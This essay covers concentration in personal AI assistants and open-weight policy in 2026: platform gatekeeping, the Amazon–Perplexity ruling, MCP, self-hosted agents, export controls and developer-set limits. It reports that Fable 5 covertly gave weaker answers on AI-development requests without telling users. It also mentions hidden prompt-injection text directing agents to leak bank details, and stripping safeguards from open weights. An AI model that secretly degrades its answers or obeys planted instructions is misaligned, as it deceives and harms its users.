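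If most people use one assistant but can switch to another within an afternoon, the large providers still have to compete for them. That competition could weaken as people hand over more passwords and errands. The episode in February doesn't rule this out, because it happened before Muse and Dots existed.

### What an independent assistant has to get past

A new assistant has to reach people's phones, where Google and Apple choose what comes built in. Google puts Gemini on Android, and in January 2026 Apple agreed to base the next version of its assistant, Siri, on Google's models. Android owners can choose a different default assistant. Apple has let iPhone owners in Japan assign the side button to another company's assistant since December 2025, when a new competition law took effect there. In most other countries, rival assistants are available on the iPhone only as ordinary apps.

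People also use AI assistants through messaging apps. ChatGPT had more than 50 million users on WhatsApp, according to OpenAI, when Meta changed the app's terms to bar general-purpose chatbots from January 2026. Meta said the chatbots strained a system it had built for shops to answer customers. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban, and in March Meta offered to let rival chatbots back in for a fee in Europe. Meta launched Muse six months later.

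The assistant then has to get into websites. Many sites block automated visitors, often for good reasons such as preventing fraud and overload. Cloudflare, whose network serves nearly a quarter of websites, keeps a list of agents that prove their identity with a cryptographic signature, which helps sites tell honest agents from criminal ones. The list could also become a chokepoint, because small developers would have to get on it, as certificate issuers have to get on browser makers' lists. Visa and Mastercard have started similar schemes to recognize approved agents at checkout.

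### Amazon against Perplexity

The main court case about blocked agents concerns Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity whose assistant can shop for users. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity then declined to send a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

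Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to stay out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case went on. The judge reasoned that the customer's permission was not enough without Amazon's, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

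The Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned that order on August 4, basing its decision on how the assistant works. According to the opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon, and that Perplexity's tool helps as an ordinary browser would. In *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the result, which it and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged.

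Amazon asked the full court to reconsider on August 18. It called the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*) and argued that the ruling takes away website owners' control over who uses their sites (EcomCrew, *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon's Court Order Was Waiting On*). The court refused on September 10, leaving the August decision in place. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith's view that the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

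The ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity concerns a temporary order. According to the trade publication Retail Insight Network, the judges limited it to the facts before them and said they were not setting general rules for AI agents. Rijo (2026) therefore goes too far in writing, in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, that no statute now lets retailers bar such agents. Amazon may still try to detect and block Perplexity's assistant by technical means.

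The court's reasoning may not protect Dots equally well. A Dot works from a cloud computer that OpenAI runs, so OpenAI's machine contacts the shop. If later courts treat that as OpenAI's own access, agents that run on the user's device will have a stronger legal position, and large sites could still negotiate with the big providers over who gets access.

### Open standards for connecting agents

An agent that uses a website by clicking is slow and breaks when the page changes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an assistant use a service without clicking through its website. The service runs a small program that lists the actions it allows, such as "find an invoice". The assistant reads the list, the model picks an action, and the service carries it out and returns the result. The service can require the user to sign in first.

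Connecting 10 assistants to 1,000 services would take 10,000 separate connectors without a standard, but only 1,010 implementations with one, because each assistant and each service needs to support the standard only once. A new assistant can then use the connectors that services built with ChatGPT in mind, so the indirect network effect benefits everyone who supports the standard.

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it a few months later. The plugins for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, include MCP connections, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's latest Codex update builds the groundwork for its upcoming super app*. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up the new foundation, with support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. By then developers had published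 more than 10,000 MCP servers, and the software for building with MCP was being downloaded 97 million times a month. Automated systems account for many of these downloads, so they are a poor measure of how many people use MCP.

No single company can now withdraw MCP, but its largest backers also sell the leading assistants. The standard doesn't require any service to let an assistant in, so a shop can refuse to offer a connector or offer one only to companies it has a contract with. The chat standard XMPP had the same weakness, since it didn't require services to connect to each other.

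### Agents that people run themselves

OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, became the best-known self-hosted agent in January 2026. It runs on the user's own computer, receives instructions through ordinary messaging apps and stores its memory in text files that the user can read, edit or copy. Within weeks, more than 100,000 people had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub, about a hundredth of the number of Muse's early accounts. Bookmarks measure interest more than use.

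Most OpenClaw users rent a model from a large company, which gives that company some control. In spring 2026 Anthropic stopped its flat-rate Claude subscriptions from covering outside programs like OpenClaw, so users had to pay for what they used or switch models. Flat rates depend on most subscribers using little, and an agent that runs all day uses a lot. OpenClaw users could switch to an open-weight model without losing their files, which is an advantage over Dots or Muse.

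Security was a serious weakness. Researchers found hundreds of malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public catalogue, some of which stole passwords. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 and handed the program to a foundation.

### Signs of re-concentration

| Measure | Reading | Change that would show re-concentration | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who use two or more assistants | About a fifth of weekly ChatGPT web users also used Gemini in March 2026 | A steady fall while people hand over more tasks | People trying several and settling on a favourite they could still leave |
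| Time needed to change provider | Minutes for notes, longer for logins | Providers blocking exports, or keeping addresses and passwords that users can't move | A short pause in exports after a security breach |
| Large sites that admit only chosen agents | Amazon lost its attempt to keep Perplexity out by court order | Sites admitting the biggest providers' agents and refusing equally well-behaved small ones | Sites blocking all bots during an attack |
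| Connectors open to any assistant | More than 10,000 public MCP servers in December 2025 | Popular services closing theirs and dealing only with one or two assistants | Developers deleting connectors nobody used |
| Fees on sales an agent completes | Meta plans one | Fees rising while shops say they can't afford to leave | Fees covering a rise in fraud and refunds |
| Use of self-hosted agents | Far below Muse's | A fall after model companies or sites refuse them | Hobbyists losing interest |

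The overlap and export measures could also mislead in the other direction. If a phone opens Gemini at the press of a button, the overlap measure will count many people as users of two assistants when they rely on only one.

### Who should hold the memory

Alex Komoroske, a former Google product director, argues for user-held memory in Techdirt's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*. He accepts that building models may be too expensive for more than a few companies, but he sees a danger in one company supplying both the model and the store of everything it knows about a person. He argues that a business that depends on attention will use that knowledge to flatter people and steer them towards sponsors, as social networks did. He wants people to share computing power but keep their own records, in a form that no one else can see and any service can use. He considers an export button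 insufficient because the provider can still read what it holds. Komoroske co-founded and runs Common Tools, so he is not neutral, but his description of the incentive fits Meta's planned fee.

The main arguments for a single provider are safety and convenience. Someone can hide text in a web page or email that tells an agent to send its owner's bank details to a stranger. A company that monitors millions of sessions can notice such an attack and protect every customer the same day, while a person running an agent at home may never hear of it. Customers also know whom to complain to or sue. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents the agent as secure and private, and OpenAI's *Introducing dots* emphasizes permissions and approvals. Both companies are describing their own products, but OpenClaw's malicious add-ons show that running your own agent carries real risk. Ortiz, who had been sceptical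 of agents, set up a Dot with almost no effort and found its suggestions impressive. Earlier personal data stores failed partly because they required much more effort from users.

If a thief gets into a single account that controls many services, or the company suspends it by mistake, the owner may lose access to email, passwords and payments all at once. Storing the assistant's notes under the user's control limits what the provider keeps, but the provider can still see any note its model uses, such as one about an illness. Hiding the notes completely requires running the model at home or on special hardware that the provider can't look inside.

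OpenClaw already comes close to the arrangement Komoroske describes, since it keeps records in text files on the user's machine and the user rents the model. Most people have no one to keep such a system secure. A separate company could do that for a monthly fee, as web hosts do for small sites. The company would then hold the records and could read them unless it encrypted them with a key only the user had, but it would have no model of its own to favour.

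## Personal AI: law and restricted access

Someone who keeps an assistant's notes on their own computer still needs permission to use a model. A government can limit who may release or run a model, and a developer can limit who may use its strongest models. In June 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ran into both limits within a week of its release.

### An export order takes a model offline

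On June 12, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), it could not check each user's nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

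In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The directive gave no specific reason, so this account is hard to check. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The Commerce Department relented at the end of June, and Fable 5 was back on July 1, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

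The day after the directive, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. *Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, reports that GLM-5.2 performs within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. Officials could switch off Fable 5 by sending a letter to one company, but withdrawing GLM-5.2 would have required finding every copy.

### The debate over open weights

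American officials were already considering action against Chinese laboratories. In June a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organizations. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

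The debate became urgent on July 16, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it had passed Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to the think tank CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Officials discussed alternatives to a ban, including limits on government purchasing, cybersecurity warnings and regulatory pressure (ChinaTechNews, *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on July 21 that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although the United States had no detailed standards yet. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distillation, training one model on another's answers (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026).

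Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including the administration adviser David Sacks feared regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors.

Twenty-five companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter on July 24 against restrictions on open-weight models (The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, and more than 270 organizations had signed by August 3. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argued that open weights keep customers from being locked into one provider and let outsiders find and fix a model's flaws. It also defended distillation as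 a common technique but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

| Company | Position at the end of July 2026 | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed on the first day, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter | Chips, to anyone who trains or runs models |
| OpenAI | Signed late, and wanted a national framework for evaluating new models quickly | Mainly closed models, though it has released an open one |
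| Google | Signed late | Mainly closed models, though it gives away smaller ones |
| Anthropic | Declined to sign, but opposed a ban | Closed models |

On July 27, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He wanted tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The same tests might still be harder for open models to pass, because testers would have to assume that someone will remove their safeguards, while a closed model can be tested with its safeguards on. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers release a model in stages, making it more or less open depending on the results of safety tests.

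### What Washington did

The administration exempted American open-weight models from its framework for testing new models before release, which it showed to AI companies on August 4, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Developers of closed models with the most advanced hacking capabilities would submit them voluntarily. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), officials might still review an open model that later became much more capable. The White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 critical technologies, as Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, so the exemption did not mean that open models had become a priority.

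By mid-October the Commerce Department had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). China's commerce ministry nevertheless objected to US sanctions on Chinese AI companies that month (Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). Listing a developer over distillation might have changed little for users. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 under its other name, Zhipu, and people still download its models.

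On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Four days later that committee and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) jointly reported that American companies already used Chinese open-weight models widely, often in ways that are hard to track. The committees recommended building an American alternative, tracking which models companies run and penalizing illicit copying. In early December Americans could still download, modify and run open weights, including Chinese ones.

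### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act exempts some open models from rules that apply to closed ones. Since August 2025, a developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence has not had to prepare some of the technical documentation that other developers must. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

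A common estimate of the calculations needed for training is

6 × parameters active at a time × tokens of training text

A model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10^25 calculations, just over the threshold. One with 10 billion would need a tenth as many. The strongest open models are therefore probably covered, while most models that run on a home computer are not. The European Commission said in 2025 that a licence isn't open-source if large users need a separate agreement, so the revenue limit in Kimi K3's licence probably disqualifies Moonshot from the exemption. These rules don't stop people from running models at home.

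China's rules could matter more, because Chinese companies release most of the strongest open models. In early July China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS. The options included barring public release. Days later President Xi Jinping gave a speech calling for more open-source development and for new laws to keep AI secure. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Xi was now praising openness in much the same language as Huang's letter.

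On October 16 China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology but exempt access through a programming interface. If the final rules treat publishing weights as deployment abroad, a Chinese company might need a licence to let foreigners download a model, though it could still sell them access to it. The ministry called the revision routine, and the draft also covers biomedicine and solar power (Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*). Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, saw a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4.

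### The case for limits

Even the signers of the July letter agree that a developer cannot control weights after releasing them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can fix it or suspend the people misusing it, but if the model is open, people can keep using the dangerous version as long as copies exist.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards, by training it further on examples of answering the harmful requests it was trained to refuse. The House committees put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing. Only one person has to pay this, because the altered copy spreads as easily as the original.

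Dangerous skills also reach open models quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview's. Withholding Mythos had given defenders about five months. Within weeks a hacker broke into several South Korean banks and other financial companies with an open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

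Amodei's greatest worry about misuse is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and delivering a defence would take years even in the best case. He considers this "at least as likely" as the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders. If he is right, waiting for evidence of harm before restricting model weights would be a terrible policy, because an epidemic would already have started by then.

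Keeping a model closed does not by itself prevent attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to target about 30 organizations. Anthropic noticed and closed the accounts, but Z.ai or DeepSeek could not cut off someone running a downloaded copy of one of their models.

The House committees also warn of dependence. They recall that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment years after a committee warned about the equipment in 2012. This argument is weaker than the one about misuse, because a company can keep running weights it has already downloaded on hardware it chooses, though it would miss later versions.

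### The case against limits

Restrictions on open weights would leave more people dependent on a few closed providers. The July letter called those providers "single points of failure", and the June directive had just shown the risk when that one order cut off Fable 5 for users around the world. Scientists would also lose models whose internals they can examine. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research."

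Some users cannot safely use a company's server. In Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein describes a dissident who needs help planning a protest overnight. A closed provider can read her requests, a government can demand them, and a spy can steal them. She may also lack a bank card the provider accepts. A model on her own laptop avoids both problems. Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which has given AI assistants to dozens of activists.

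Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone aren't yet powerful enough to run the agents that activists need. A dissident with an ordinary laptop would have to use a weaker model, though drafting a leaflet or translating a report doesn't require a frontier model. He overstates the opposition when he asks why the top American companies oppose open weights, because Google and OpenAI had signed the letter and Amodei had rejected a ban. But he is right that support for open weights depends on a few people. When Huang briefly resigned as head of Nvidia, people in the industry feared that American support for open models would fade.

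### Whether a ban could work

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented. The answer probably depends on the size of the model.

Even compressed, Kimi K3 needs about two and a half times as much memory as Amazon's Ergo, and that much memory costs nearly $30,000 at current prices. Very few people will buy it, so most use of Kimi K3 goes through hosting companies, which officials can find. A ban on hosting it would end most legal use in the United States, even though the file would still circulate. A model that fits on a laptop is more like the encryption programs that spread despite export controls, because police would have to search people's computers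 to find it.

A ban on hosting would do little against criminals, who can rent computers under false names or abroad. It would mainly affect ordinary firms, and individuals who can't afford the hardware. Amodei similarly argues that a ban on use by American businesses would do little to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate companies. New York's 3D printer law likewise doesn't cover printers people already own.

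The sites that distribute weights are another possible chokepoint. Gladstein reports that Nvidia has acquired Hugging Face, the best-known of these sites. Nvidia profits when people run open models, so it has good reason to keep the site open. But it also needs the US government's permission to export chips, and a government that wanted a model removed could now ask a single large company to do it.

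### Limits that developers set

Developers keep some of their strongest models to themselves, such as the unreleased models that found the cryptographic weaknesses in December, and give others only to vetted users. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a few partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. In July two people told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which organizations could use the newest models, a decision the companies had previously made themselves (ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases.

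Vetted access can be a short stage before general release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and released Fable 5, its first public model of that class, 63 days later. But Fable 5 had extra safeguards, so some hacking capabilities remained available only to vetted users.

Identity checks are a less visible restriction. Since 2025 OpenAI has asked organizations for a government ID before they can use some advanced models through its programming interface. Export rules could make such checks much more common. If a government again barred foreigners from a model, a developer that knew every user's nationality could keep serving everyone else. Without that information, it would have to shut the model down, as Anthropic did.

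A developer can also give people access to a model but limit what it does for them. Fable 5's 319-page system card disclosed that the model would give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the reaction. The researcher Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for AI research while hampering everyone else who tried. Anthropic estimated that the limits affected 0.03 percent of traffic and said they avoided helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms."

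Within about a day Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limits visible. It kept the limits, though Willison (2026) thought removing them would have been much better. The limits affected a small share of traffic, which is only partly reassuring because the people affected were the ones most likely to build a competing model.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski argues that Anthropic's real mistake was assuming that the decision was its to make. He helped found the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, both of which signed the July letter. He warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do the most advanced work only by joining one of a few private companies, and proposes a publicly supported research centre with enough computing power to offer an alternative. He concedes that the centre could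 not match the largest laboratories' budgets. He does not explain who should decide when a model is too dangerous to share, a question his centre would also face if it reached the frontier.

Moonshot tried a different kind of limit, which works even after release. The Next Web reported in October that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, but its predecessor scored only 33 percent, so the filter removed about a sixth of the improvement. Filtering has an advantage over trained refusals because users can't uncover a skill the model never learned, but someone with the right data could still teach the model that skill.

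### Signs that permission is narrowing

| Measure | Reading in December 2026 | Change that would show re-concentration | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to publish and run open weights | No US ban, extra EU duties for the largest models, draft export controls in China | Licences for ordinary models, or a final Chinese rule that ends foreign downloads | A narrow safety rule that covers a few models and leaves most use untouched |
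| Government orders to withdraw a model | One known US order, lifted in under three weeks | Repeated orders with no published reasons or right of appeal | A short suspension while a developer fixes a flaw |
| Time from vetted to public access | About two months for Anthropic's Mythos class | Delays of more than a year, or strong models that never reach the public | Longer testing after one sudden jump in hacking skill |
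| Requests that developers limit | AI development, an estimated 0.03% of Fable 5's traffic in June | Limits spreading to any work that competes with the developer | Clumsy filters that the developer soon corrects |
| Identity checks | Required for some business access | ID for everyday use, or refusals by nationality | Age checks that keep no record of the user |
| Hosts and download sites | Many hosts, with Nvidia owning the best-known download site | Several hosts dropping legal models under official pressure | A site removing files that contain malware |

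A narrow safety rule can also come to cover more models without being amended. When EU legislators agreed on the threshold of 10^25 calculations in 2023, probably only one or two models had passed it, but dozens had by 2025. Similarly, a rule written in April 2026 to stop the release of any model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would at first have covered one company's model, but by September it would also have covered a free Chinese one. Counting the models a rule covers each year would show this sooner than reading its text.
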